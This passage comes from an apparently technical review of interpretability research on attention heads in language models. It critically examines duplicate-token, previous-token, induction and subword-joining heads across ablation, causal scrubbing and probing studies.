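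GPT-2 Medium answers only half of these questions correctly, partly because its inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the head that lowers scores, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. This shows that the mover heads respond to inhibition in a second task, but the researchers had to know the answers to intervene, so it doesn't show that the model could find them unaided.

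Other tasks reuse much less of the name task's circuit. GPT-2 Medium uses a circuit of 18 components to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only three of them, all induction heads, are also in the name task's circuit.

Showing that a task needs a duplicate-token head also doesn't show that it needs duplicate detection. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues series of numerals, number words and months placed among other words. Removing head 0.1 from their circuit lowered performance by 44% for numerals, 79% for number words and 52% for months. But in the algorithm they propose, other heads recognise members of the series, and a late feed-forward layer computes the next one.

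Head 0.1 might matter in these prompts because it links recurring words, such as "born" and "in". It might equally matter because, when nothing repeats, it attends mostly to the current token and adds a transformed copy of that token's vector, which any later component can use. A broader ablation supports this second possibility. When Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, replaced head 0.1's output with its average, perplexity rose by 3.8% on sentences with a repeated word and by 5.6% on sentences without one.

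### When both names repeat

A model that drops every repeated name should fail when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the second "John". The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The duplicate signal therefore matters, but the model still gets most sentences right when both names repeat.

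Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran similar prompts through both the full model and the 26-head circuit. The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeats | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
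| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit's advantage comes from how researchers isolate it. Only "John" repeats in the original task, so they keep the duplicate-token heads' outputs at the second "John" and replace them with averages at every other position. When "Mary" also repeats, the isolated circuit therefore receives no usable signal of that repetition and still steers the prediction away from "John". When Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the later copies of "Mary", performance fell towards the full model's. The new circuits needed no additional heads.

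In the full model, head 3.0 treats the two repeated names about equally, but in the isolated circuit it strongly favours "John". Heads 0.1 and 0.10 behave the same way in both because they are in the first layer, where no earlier head can affect their attention. Three layers have already added to the residual stream that head 3.0 reads, so its attention pattern must depend partly on other heads. The isolated circuit keeps heads 0.1 and 0.10 at the second "John" but not at the second "Mary". Their output may help head 3.0 find the earlier copy of the name, though Nainani and colleagues didn't test this.

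The full model still has to choose between two repeated names. It does so partly through inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9, which continue to attend mainly to the second "John", while head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the repeats. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues trace this to previous-token head 2.2, which attends more strongly to whichever name comes first.

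A repeat can also have very little effect. If "Mary" recurs only in the name of a place, as in "Mary Park", GPT-2 small's logit difference falls by 0.23 on average and its accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads still attend to the earlier "Mary" about as strongly as they would for a repeated "John". But the inhibition heads mostly keep attending to the second "John", so the signal at "Mary" has little influence on the prediction.

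### Membership tests and false matches

These experiments mostly concern names, but Balogh argues that some of the same heads perform a more general membership test, which checks whether any given token has already occurred. Balogh compares them to a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that records a set without storing its items. Adding an item switches on a few bits in a fixed-length row, and a query checks whether all of an item's bits are on. The filter never misses a recorded item, but false positives become more common as the row fills up.

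Balogh tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which a word such as "doctor" was either repeated or replaced by a synonym such as "physician". A second test used 200-token sequences with varying numbers of distinct tokens near the start, followed by new ones. A new token counted as a false positive if more than 10% of its attention went to the earlier tokens.

| Head | Attention to an exact repeat | Attention to a synonym, relative to a repeat | False positives, 5 distinct tokens | False positives, 180 distinct tokens |
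|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 8% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 1.11 | 48% | 29% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 28% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Only head 1.11's error rate rises as a Bloom filter's does when it fills up. Balogh fits the Bloom filter formula to this head's error rates almost perfectly, but the fit is weak evidence. The formula has two free parameters, and only two of the five data points are informative because the other three are at exactly 100%. The fitted filter also sets 0.86 bits per item, while a real filter must set at least one.

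The softmax alone could produce such a curve. If a new token scores its default target, such as itself, $g$ higher than each unrelated earlier token, then its total attention to $n$ unrelated tokens is $n/(n + e^g)$, ignoring the other tokens in the sequence. With $g = 4$, the total passes 10% at seven tokens. With $g = 8$, it is still below 6% at 180. If the 10% threshold applies to the total, as it does in a related test in the paper, heads 1.11 and 0.5 could work in the same way and differ only in how far they separate matches from other tokens. An attention head has a separate key for every earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress them as a Bloom filter does, which makes errors because it discards the items and keeps only the bits.

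Balogh first counted head 3.0 as a fourth filter, then reclassified it as a head that attends broadly to everything earlier, because it produced false positives in every condition. But a head can also do badly on this test because of where it attends when there is nothing to match. Head 3.0 gives the current token little attention by default, so when a token is new, most of the attention must go to earlier positions. Balogh's other measurements show that the head does pick out repeats, giving 28% of its attention to an exact repeat and 0.5% to a random earlier position. Balogh also ranks it only 50th of 144 as a duplicate-token head, which conflicts with its high scores in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Yamagiwa and colleagues. Together with the interventions, those high scores make the original label more convincing.

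The evidence for broader matching is also less striking than it looks. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 average 0.70 on an index of how well heads respond to repeats other than names, while other duplicate-token heads average 0.49. But these three rank first, second and fourth in Balogh's list of duplicate-token heads, and the comparison group is made up of weaker heads from the top 15. Balogh acknowledges that the three were already known as duplicate-token heads, and Wang and colleagues' random-token test had already shown that 0.1 responds to more than names.

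Balogh also measured how exact the match is. When the later word's vector had a cosine of 0.9 with the earlier word's, as with close variants, the rate of false matches was 37% for head 0.5, 58% for head 0.1 and 85% for head 1.11. At a cosine of 0.4, all three rates were 1% or less. One would expect this gradual decline from a dot product between similar vectors, and the name "duplicate-token head" is adequate as long as "duplicate" includes near matches.

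"Membership test" also leaves out location, which the name task depends on. Some neurons in GPT-2 small's first feed-forward layer make this information explicit. Head 0.5 divides its attention about equally among all copies of the current token, including the current one, and passes on their position vectors. Neuron 1168 reads those vectors so that earlier positions push its activation up. If $c(i)$ is the contribution from position $i$, a token at position $i$ whose $n$ copies stand at $i_1, \dots, i_n$ receives

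$$c(i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(c(i_k) - c(i)\big)$$

Because $c$ falls almost linearly with position, the second term is proportional to the average distance back to the copies, counting the current copy as zero. For a word at positions 200 and 500, that average is 150 tokens. The first term depends on the current token's position, which would obscure this signal, but other heads in the same layer largely cancel it. After the first 200 tokens, the positional input for a word without a repeat stays close to −0.2.

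An average distance of 100 tokens adds about 1.0 to the neuron's activation, so the neuron activates mainly on distant repeats. Many of the words that activate it most are key terms that recur about once a paragraph. This account comes from reading weights and activations, and it is still unknown whether later layers use the neuron's output.

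## Interventions on previous-token heads

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* strictly tested the standard account of induction, in which a later head matches the tag left by a previous-token head. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, used a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no other layers. It tested how well the model would still predict text if information could reach its induction heads only by the routes in that account.

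### Swapping whatever should not matter

Take "my cat saw her cat" again. According to the standard account, the induction head's key at "saw" depends only on the token before it, "cat". If that is right, everything else that feeds into the key could come from an unrelated text without doing any harm. The test has three steps:

1. Pair each text with a random other text.
2. Compute every input that the hypothesis calls relevant from the original text, and every other input from the random one.
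3. Measure how well the model predicts the next token of the original text.

The full method can also swap inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, but the induction experiments mostly needed only the swaps described here.

The team tested predictions that follow tokens for which induction tends to help. The model's normal loss there was 0.160. When the entire output of the two induction heads came from the random text, the loss rose to 0.213. If $L$ is the loss after the swaps, the share of performance recovered is

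$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The first hypothesis was that the induction heads' values and queries come directly from the token at their own position, and that their keys come only from the previous token, through the previous-token head. It recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The team then revised the hypothesis until it recovered 86%.

| Part of the hypothesis tested | First version | Revised version |
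|---|---|---|
| Values | 90% | 97% |
| Keys | 79% | 91% |
| Queries | 51% | 97% |
| All three together | 35% | 86% |

The claim about the previous-token head did fairly well when tested by itself. The weakest claim was that queries depend only on the current token's own vector.

Three changes account for the improvement. First, other first-layer heads also attend partly to the current or previous token, and the induction heads use their output. Allowing for this raised the total to 62%. Second, the induction heads match up to three consecutive tokens instead of one, and accounting for that raised the total to 76%. Third, three first-layer heads attend to copies of the current token. This model keeps position information out of its values, so in the first layer a copy of a token provides exactly the same vector as the token itself. These duplicate-token heads therefore mostly give the induction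 heads a transformed version of the current token, and treating them that way raised the total to 86%.

The previous-token head also sometimes attends to other tokens. When the apostrophe in "I've" took up two tokens, the head at "ve" skipped over it and attended to "I". After "a" or "an" it tended to attend two tokens back, and at a full stop it gave the current token more attention than usual. Including a crude list of such exceptions raised the total to 89%.

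### A stricter measure

Averaging changes in loss across tokens can make a hypothesis look better than it is, because increases on some tokens cancel out decreases on others. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) avoided this by taking the absolute change in loss at every token, using ordinary web text and a model of the same design. By this measure, the simple hypothesis explained only 28.2%, and their final version explained 73.5%.

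The previous-token head attends almost entirely to the previous token, but another first-layer head attends to several recent ones. Widening the window to three tokens improved the score for keys and queries together from 52.5% to 59.5%. The last 18 points of the total had little to do with previous tokens, because one of the two induction heads also copies words that tend to recur in a text, whatever came before them. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from this copying rather than from a fault in the account of induction.

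The percentages can fall below zero and don't measure how much of the mechanism someone has understood. In later comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, one of its authors credited the work with showing that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. In another comment, a member of the research team admitted to being confused about how to interpret the numbers. It is safest to treat the percentages as comparisons, which indicate that the simple account leaves out connections this model uses and that the previous-token head is one of several contributors.

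### Three heads that can replace one another

These experiments keep some routes and scramble the rest. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, also removed heads outright. They trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer on short sequences of images and labels. Each sequence shows two images with their labels, then repeats one image, and the model has to give its label. Labels change from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise them. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels shown.

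Three first-layer heads had a previous-token pattern. The team removed all three and then restored either the attention weights or the value vectors that the second layer would normally have computed. They did the same with the other five heads.

| First-layer heads removed | Second layer's attention restored | Second layer's values restored |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
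| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

As a group, the previous-token heads affect where later heads attend but contribute almost nothing to what those heads copy. The other five heads do the reverse. This separation is about as clean as any measured in this area, but it is incomplete. Without the previous-token heads, accuracy was still about 20 points above guessing between the two labels, so some of the matching information probably reaches the second layer from the other five.

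The division is much less clear for individual heads. When Singh and colleagues removed the three heads one at a time, only head 2 seemed to matter much. When they instead kept only one head in each layer, each of the three was enough to lift at least one strong induction head above 50%, and the best pair reached 90%. Head 2 could support three induction heads, head 5 could support two, and head 1 only one. Removing head 1 or head 5 alone had hidden its contribution because the remaining heads could do the same work.

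The second layer had the same redundancy. Its strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven reached about 98% without it.

### Supplying the pattern during training

Singh and colleagues also intervened during training, using a method they call clamping. They hold part of the computation at its ideal value from the first step and observe how the rest develops. Normally the loss plateaus for a long time, then drops abruptly as induction forms. If the plateau were mainly due to the lack of a previous-token head, supplying one should remove the plateau.

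When one first-layer head was fixed to attend perfectly to the previous token, the loss curve kept much the same shape. When the team supplied the copied information as well as the attention pattern, the drop was still abrupt, and even sharper, but took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. This comparison overstates the effect of previous-token heads, because the clamp also kept the copied token separate from the current one, so later heads didn't have to learn to tell them apart.

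The loss fell smoothly from the start only when the team supplied the entire matching operation and left the model to learn to copy the label. From this and similar runs, they conclude that the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer have to develop together.

A toy model explains why three parts that depend on one another produce a plateau. Reduced to single numbers, it has a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, and training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to

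$$(1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already at 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Each part learns slowly until the others work, so a perfect previous-token pattern removes only some of the delay.

Two further runs show that the previous-token pattern alone isn't enough for a network to learn quickly. In one, the team forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, and learning slowed severely. They suspect that some of those heads normally help with copying the label. In the other, they gave new networks a frozen first layer from a fully trained one. The new networks learned much faster if they had started from the same random weights as the donor. All the donors had working previous-token heads, but each wrote information about the previous token in its own directions of the residual stream, and the second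 layer still had to learn to read them.

### From induction to other tasks

Larger models also use the previous token for tasks other than completing repeated patterns. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies Gemma 2 9B on "off-by-one addition", in which the answers in the prompt's worked examples are all one too high and the model has to continue in the same way. It reports that removing a group of previous-token heads almost completely returned the model to ordinary addition. Each head contributed distinct information, and two pairs had opposing effects on the answer.

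The broadest test covers four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the same models as in the survey of training checkpoints. The first task is name identification, as in the sentence about Mary and John. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the successor task, it must give the next item in a list of five days, months or numbers. In the variable-binding task, it is given two facts, such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome.", and must complete "Anna lives in".

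The table gives each model's normal accuracy, with the change in percentage points after removal in brackets.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name identification | 90.4% (−82) | 87.8% (+6) | 58.6% (+26) |
| Greater-than | 99.6% (0) | 99.6% (−0.2) | 99.6% (−6.0) |
| Successor | 78.8% (−28.0) | 80.5% (no figure stated) | 76.3% (−57.6) |
| Variable binding | 49.0% (−5.8) | 79.0% (−32.0) | 91.0% (−37.6) |

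The largest effect is on names in Pythia, where accuracy falls to about 8%. GPT-2 small's route through induction heads can't be the main one in Pythia, because removing Pythia's three strongest induction heads lowered accuracy by only 1 point. Pythia also depends on heads in later layers. When Xu removed ten of these, chosen because they attend to the names, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model on average scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

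Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads made it better at predicting names. This improvement is probably weak evidence of how the model chooses between names. Before the removal, OLMoE already scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of the prompts, but on about 41% of them some other word, such as "the", scored higher than both. Removing the heads may simply have made those other words less likely.

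Previous-token heads can be expected to matter for variable binding. The last word, "in", has already appeared before both cities, so a head that matches only that word can't tell them apart, and the model has to carry the name forward somehow. In both OLMo and OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads hurt performance more than removing any other group. In Pythia, it hurt performance less than removing five random heads from later layers, but Pythia could barely do the task to begin with.

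Xu counts previous-token heads as the most important group for three of four tasks in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. The evidence for greater-than, one of the three, is weak. Removing the previous-token heads lowered performance by 6.0 points, against 4.6 for heads chosen for that task, but the order reverses when the measure is the gap between the scores of right and wrong years. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models depend more on previous-token heads than other models do, but the remaining evidence comes from two tasks in one model, and Xu presents the idea as a hypothesis to test on other mixture-of-experts models.

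### The same pattern, different roles

The eight heads removed from Pythia 1B include its two nearly perfect previous-token heads. The model cannot handle names without these eight heads, but removing them has no measurable effect on its accuracy in the greater-than task. Attention scores would not help predict this difference, since the heads are the same in both cases. A strong attention pattern shows what information a head can supply, but whether that information is needed depends on the task and the rest of the model.

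Heads selected because they attend to the answer can lower a model's accuracy. Xu picked the five heads in Pythia that attend most strongly from the end of a variable-binding prompt to the correct city. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them alone also raised it. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text. In OLMo, removing the five heads chosen in the same way lowered accuracy by 26.6 points, although all five also attend mainly to the first token.

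A group of heads may still contribute to a task even if removing it doesn't change accuracy. All three models get 99.6% on greater-than, so a head could contribute a good deal without determining the answer. When Xu removed the five heads chosen for this task in OLMo, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the gap between the scores of right and wrong years shrank by 1.98 from its normal 5.0. Xu doesn't report how removing the previous-token heads in Pythia or OLMo affects this gap, so they may still have a modest role there.

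### Compensation and collateral damage

Measuring a head's importance by removing it can understate that importance if other heads take over, or overstate it if the removal disturbs everything downstream.

The image task is a clear case of compensation, and the same may happen in language models. Xu removed three previous-token heads one at a time from the GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Each removal lowered induction accuracy by at most 1 point, compared with 5 to 10 points for each of three induction heads. Removing a whole group of heads reduces the room for compensation but doesn't eliminate it. Pythia 1B has five weaker previous-token heads that fell below the cutoff for Xu's group, each with roughly 16–28% of its attention on the previous token. These five were still in place when removing the group of eight had no effect on the greater-than task.

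How much removing a head's output disrupts unrelated computation depends on what replaces it. Setting the output to zero gives later layers an input they may never have seen in training. Redwood Research argues that zeroing tests the wrong claim, because researchers usually want to know whether a head carries information that matters, not whether the model could do without the head. Substituting the head's output from another text keeps the output realistic and removes only its connection to the current text.

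Adding noise to a head's input can have a different effect from substituting another input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried both on head 5.6 in GPT-2 small, a partial previous-token head. They used prompts that end in a number and a hyphen, such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number in this head's input lowered that rate to 82.5%, while substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen. Only the noise test could reveal this, because the substitution still gave the head a number.

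It is unclear which kind of replacement produced the results for the three larger models. Xu describes replacing a head's output with its average and credits the procedure to the earlier paper, but the procedure described in that paper sets the outputs to zero.

The evidence on previous-token heads is weakest on the usual check for general damage, which is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. Xu reports that removing previous-token heads reduces induction on random tokens to between 0% and 0.3% in all three models, but it was only 1.0–4.8% to begin with. In OLMoE, removing random heads lowered it by 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 for the previous-token heads. The random-head results in every model are also identical to those reported as the control for the much smaller groups of induction heads, so they don't seem to come from random groups that match the previous-token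 heads in number and layer.

The effect of removing random heads varies widely. In nine random draws from Pythia 1B, induction accuracy after removal ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4% with no heads removed. For the four composed tasks, Xu repeated the random removals ten times, but tabulates them only for the heads chosen for each task. Those figures still allow a rough comparison. On the successor task, removing five random heads from a mix of early and later layers lowered Pythia's score by 21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5, so a loss of 28 points is well within the range of chance. The same test lowered OLMoE's score by an average of 21 points, with a standard deviation of 32, so even its loss of 57.6 points is less decisive than it looks.

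The 82-point loss on names in Pythia is harder to attribute to chance, and so are the losses on variable binding in OLMo and OLMoE, where removing five random heads lowered performance by at most about 6 points. Those random heads mostly came from later layers, though, where removals tend to do less harm. These experiments also don't show how much each head in a group contributes. Xu didn't try the test that worked on the image task, keeping one previous-token head and removing the others, so one or two of the eight or nine heads could account for most of the effect.

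## Probing and patching: how word pieces are joined into words

Models also need nearby tokens to join word pieces into words, a process called detokenization. Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones, so "Libertarian" may become "Libert" and "arian". The vector for "arian" holds almost no information about politics. The model can't use "arian" while processing "Libert", because tokens can't attend to later ones, so detokenization can finish only once the model reaches "arian".

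### Copying and combining

The usual account has three steps:

1. An attention head at the last piece attends to the earlier pieces.
2. It copies their identity into its own directions of the residual stream, separate from those that hold the current token.
3. The feed-forward layers turn the combination into the meaning of the whole word.

The separate directions preserve order. If the head added the earlier word's vector unchanged, "house" plus "boat" would give the same sum as "boat" plus "house". The third step is necessary because addition can't capture what is special about a pair. With addition alone, "social security" would differ from "social media" in exactly the way that "national security" differs from "national media". A neuron with a threshold avoids this. Let $a$ be 1 if the previous word is "social" and $b$ be 1 if the current word is "security", with both 0 otherwise. Then

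$$\text{activation} = \max(0,\; a + b - 1.5)$$

is positive only when both words are present.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such neurons in Pythia models using 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They wanted neurons that activate on the pair but not on either word with a different partner. They found many that did this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text these neurons also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

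The model can still identify a compound by combining several of these neurons. Adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. This works because few pairs activate all three neurons. If each responded to a random 1% of all word pairs, only one pair in a million would activate all three. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model needs these neurons.

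In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) studied how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays when the name takes up two tokens. They reduced the process to five feed-forward layers (2 to 6), which look up the two tokens and map them to a sport. Here the later steps produce a fact about the person as well as a representation of the name.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues propose detokenization as the first of four stages of processing. They regard the first layer as an extension of the token embedding because removing it does so much damage. They infer that some early heads must copy nearby tokens, but they call their evidence tentative and note that the stages overlap.

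### Whole words at the last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a word's last token comes to represent the whole word. They gave Llama 2 7B real words of two to four tokens and nonwords made by shuffling the tokens. A simple classifier distinguished them with 89% accuracy from the last token's vector. For words of three or more tokens, accuracy from the second-to-last token was only 61%, so the signal mostly appears once the word is complete.

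The next experiment artificially split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". By about layer 15, the last piece's vector was closer to the original word's input vector than to any other in more than 80% of cases. When typos caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

Words outside the vocabulary have no input vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out every piece correctly 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Success doesn't prove that the pieces have merged, because a vector that stored them separately might also let the model spell the word.

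The feed-forward layers seem to be essential for joining the pieces. The team split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward updates in which they could read the whole word. The recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had little effect. This test is partly circular, since the same decoding method selected the updates and scored the result. To avoid this problem, the team also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy was 88% with no updates removed, 74% after random removals and 41% after removing the updates that carried the country's name.

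*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that every model tested also recovered many ordinary word tokens in its hidden states when given text one character at a time.

### What happens to the pieces

If a whole-word representation replaces a word's pieces, the pieces should become harder to recover from the model's vectors. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last piece of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding pieces dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop.

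The team turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be how far the probe's probability for the correct token, $i$ places from position $t$, falls between layers 1 and 9. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} \pm\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

with a plus sign if the token that becomes harder to read lies inside the sequence and a minus sign if it lies outside. "Calgary", which Llama 2 reads as "Cal", "g" and "ary", should score well. The fragment "g", "ary" loses points if "Cal", which lies outside it, also fades.

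The score is poor at finding individual words. Using it on 500 Wikipedia articles yielded about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. These included less than 2% of the articles' multi-token words. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Erasure is therefore clear on average but unreliable for identifying any one word. A failed probe also shows only that the pieces' identities are no longer in the form it was trained to detect, so they could survive in another form.

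Later heads use the last piece of an item to represent the whole item. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that some heads in Llama 2 7B copy entire concepts and others copy single tokens. The concept-copying heads tend to attend to the last token of a multi-token name, while the token-copying heads tend to attend to the next token in the sequence, as ordinary induction heads do.

### Swapping one piece of a word

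Most of this evidence concerns whole layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the role of attention from that of the feed-forward layers by comparing pairs of artificially split words. The words in each pair differ only in the first piece, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", or only in the second, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od".

They scored each split by how similar the last piece's vector, near the end of the network, was to the intact word's vector. Each pair contained one split that worked well and one that worked badly. They copied one component's output from the good run into the bad run and measured how far the vector moved towards the good word.

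When only the first piece differed, copying the attention output in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap. For example, the model's vector for "error" moved much closer to its vector for "poor". The model's next-token prediction also matched the one for the intact good word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. The good split itself matched 60.4% of the time, and copying from an unrelated word produced a match only 3.9% of the time.

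When only the second piece differed, the same attention swap closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention had already supplied the same first piece in both runs, so whether the pieces were joined depended on what the feed-forward layer did with it. This roughly matches the usual account of what each component does.

Three of the layer's heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and all three closed 39%, so they evidently work jointly. The remaining heads contribute a little. The heads' output has a cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding, so the attention step supplies only partial information about the word.

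Busigin and Pinter also scaled the feed-forward output up and down and found a smooth response. They conclude that the layer doesn't retrieve words from a store, contrary to what Kaplan and colleagues had proposed. But they scaled the output after the layer had computed it. Adding half of a retrieved vector would also give an intermediate result, so this test can't rule out retrieval.

### Longer words and other models

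A previous-token head can't reach from the last piece of a five-piece word to the first. Busigin and Pinter found that the middle pieces pass information along. Each middle position contributes over a window of two or three layers, and the window moves about one layer deeper with each position. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered the final similarity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the longer words, the combined drop was about 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, so the positions partly compensate for one another.

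The extra steps require few additional layers. Two-token words were 80% of the way to the good word's representation by layer 2, and six-token words reached that point by layer 6.

The division between attention and feed-forward layers held in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the newest of which dates from 2024. The speed varied with the position encoding, as these results for two-token words show:

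| Model | Position encoding | Gap closed by the end of layer 1 | First layer to close 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 83% | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 61% | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 52% | 2 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 51% | 5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 4% | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 2% | 7 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 16% | 10 |

All six RoPE models reached 80% by layer 3, while the five with learned absolute positions took until layer 5 or later. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are the most useful pair to compare because they share training data and a tokenizer, although GPT-J is much larger.

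Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can attend one token back directly, while models without RoPE must first compute which token is adjacent. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with GPT-2 small, whose most precise previous-token head depends on less precise heads in earlier layers. Kamoda and colleagues found matches between word pieces in GPT-2 small's first layer. If the larger GPT-2 models are a guide, those matches are only the first step in joining the pieces into words.

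### Previous-token heads and subword-joining heads

A plain previous-token head would bring "Libert" to "arian", but it would also bring "her" to "cat" in "my cat saw her cat". Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, identified a more selective kind of head in Llama 2 7B. They measured influence instead of attention weight, by asking how close the vector that a head moves from each token comes to the combined result of the attention block. Their two definitions are:

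- **Previous-token head:** in at least 70% of cases, more than half of the head's influence comes from the previous token.
- **Subword-joining head:** in at least 70% of cases, a later piece takes more than half of the head's influence from earlier pieces of the same word. In at least 70% of cases, the head's total influence on a word's first piece is no more than 0.005%. The head must also not qualify as a previous-token head.

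A previous-token head and a joining head can behave identically at "arian". At "cat", the previous-token head copies "her", while the joining head adds almost nothing. It can do this by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

On 1,000 sentences of web text, Ferrando and Voita found several heads of each kind. The joining heads were in the lower layers and were among the most influential there. Almost all the previous-token heads were by far the most influential in their layers. Ferrando and Voita measured how much the heads contributed, but did not remove them to test whether the model could still join word pieces into words.

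The token alone may be enough to activate a joining head. Llama 2 marks tokens that begin a word with a leading space, so "arian" without one must continue a word. A head could attend backwards for such tokens and to the first token otherwise, as Zhu and colleagues' hand-built "attention chooser" does. Ferrando and Voita did not test whether their heads work this way.

A head that switches off at the start of every word can't join "social" to "security", or a first name to a surname. That takes a head that also attends across word boundaries. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues cite the athlete study as an example of previous-token heads joining two-token names.

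The evidence therefore supports both kinds of head, probably for different cases. Kaplan and colleagues' attention measurements are consistent with this. In Llama 2's early layers, the second piece of a word attended strongly to the first, while whole words attended much less to their neighbours. In later layers, whole words attended more strongly to their neighbours than second pieces did to first pieces. These measurements are averages over all heads, so they could reflect a mixture of the two kinds.

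It is still unclear which kind of head joins the pieces in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, because their inputs contained only a start marker and two pieces, so both kinds would attend to the same token. In a control with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention swap closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The three heads may be nearly inactive between whole words, as joining heads would be, or they may copy the neighbour every time and later layers may make less use of the copy. Measuring the three heads' influence on ordinary word pairs would help show which explanation is right.

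### Rejecting the wrong neighbours

Gurnee and colleagues' compound neurons respond to a specific pair of words and mostly don't respond when either word appears with a different one. Much of what a previous-token head copies may therefore fail to activate them, so a model doesn't have to filter out unrelated neighbours at the attention step.

Failed joins also suggest that the feed-forward layers are involved. Llama 2 represents "shown" well when the word is split into "sh" and "own", but not when it is split into "show" and "n". In the second case it predicts "ights" as the next token, as if "n" had begun the word "nights". When two splits share a first piece and only one is joined successfully, their attention outputs are nearly interchangeable, as the swaps above showed. The feed-forward layer must therefore recognise the pair before it can produce the word.

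The selection seems to happen in two places. Joining heads limit which neighbours reach the last piece, and feed-forward layers respond only to combinations they have learned. No experiment has measured how much each contributes on ordinary text.

### Looking phrases up in a table

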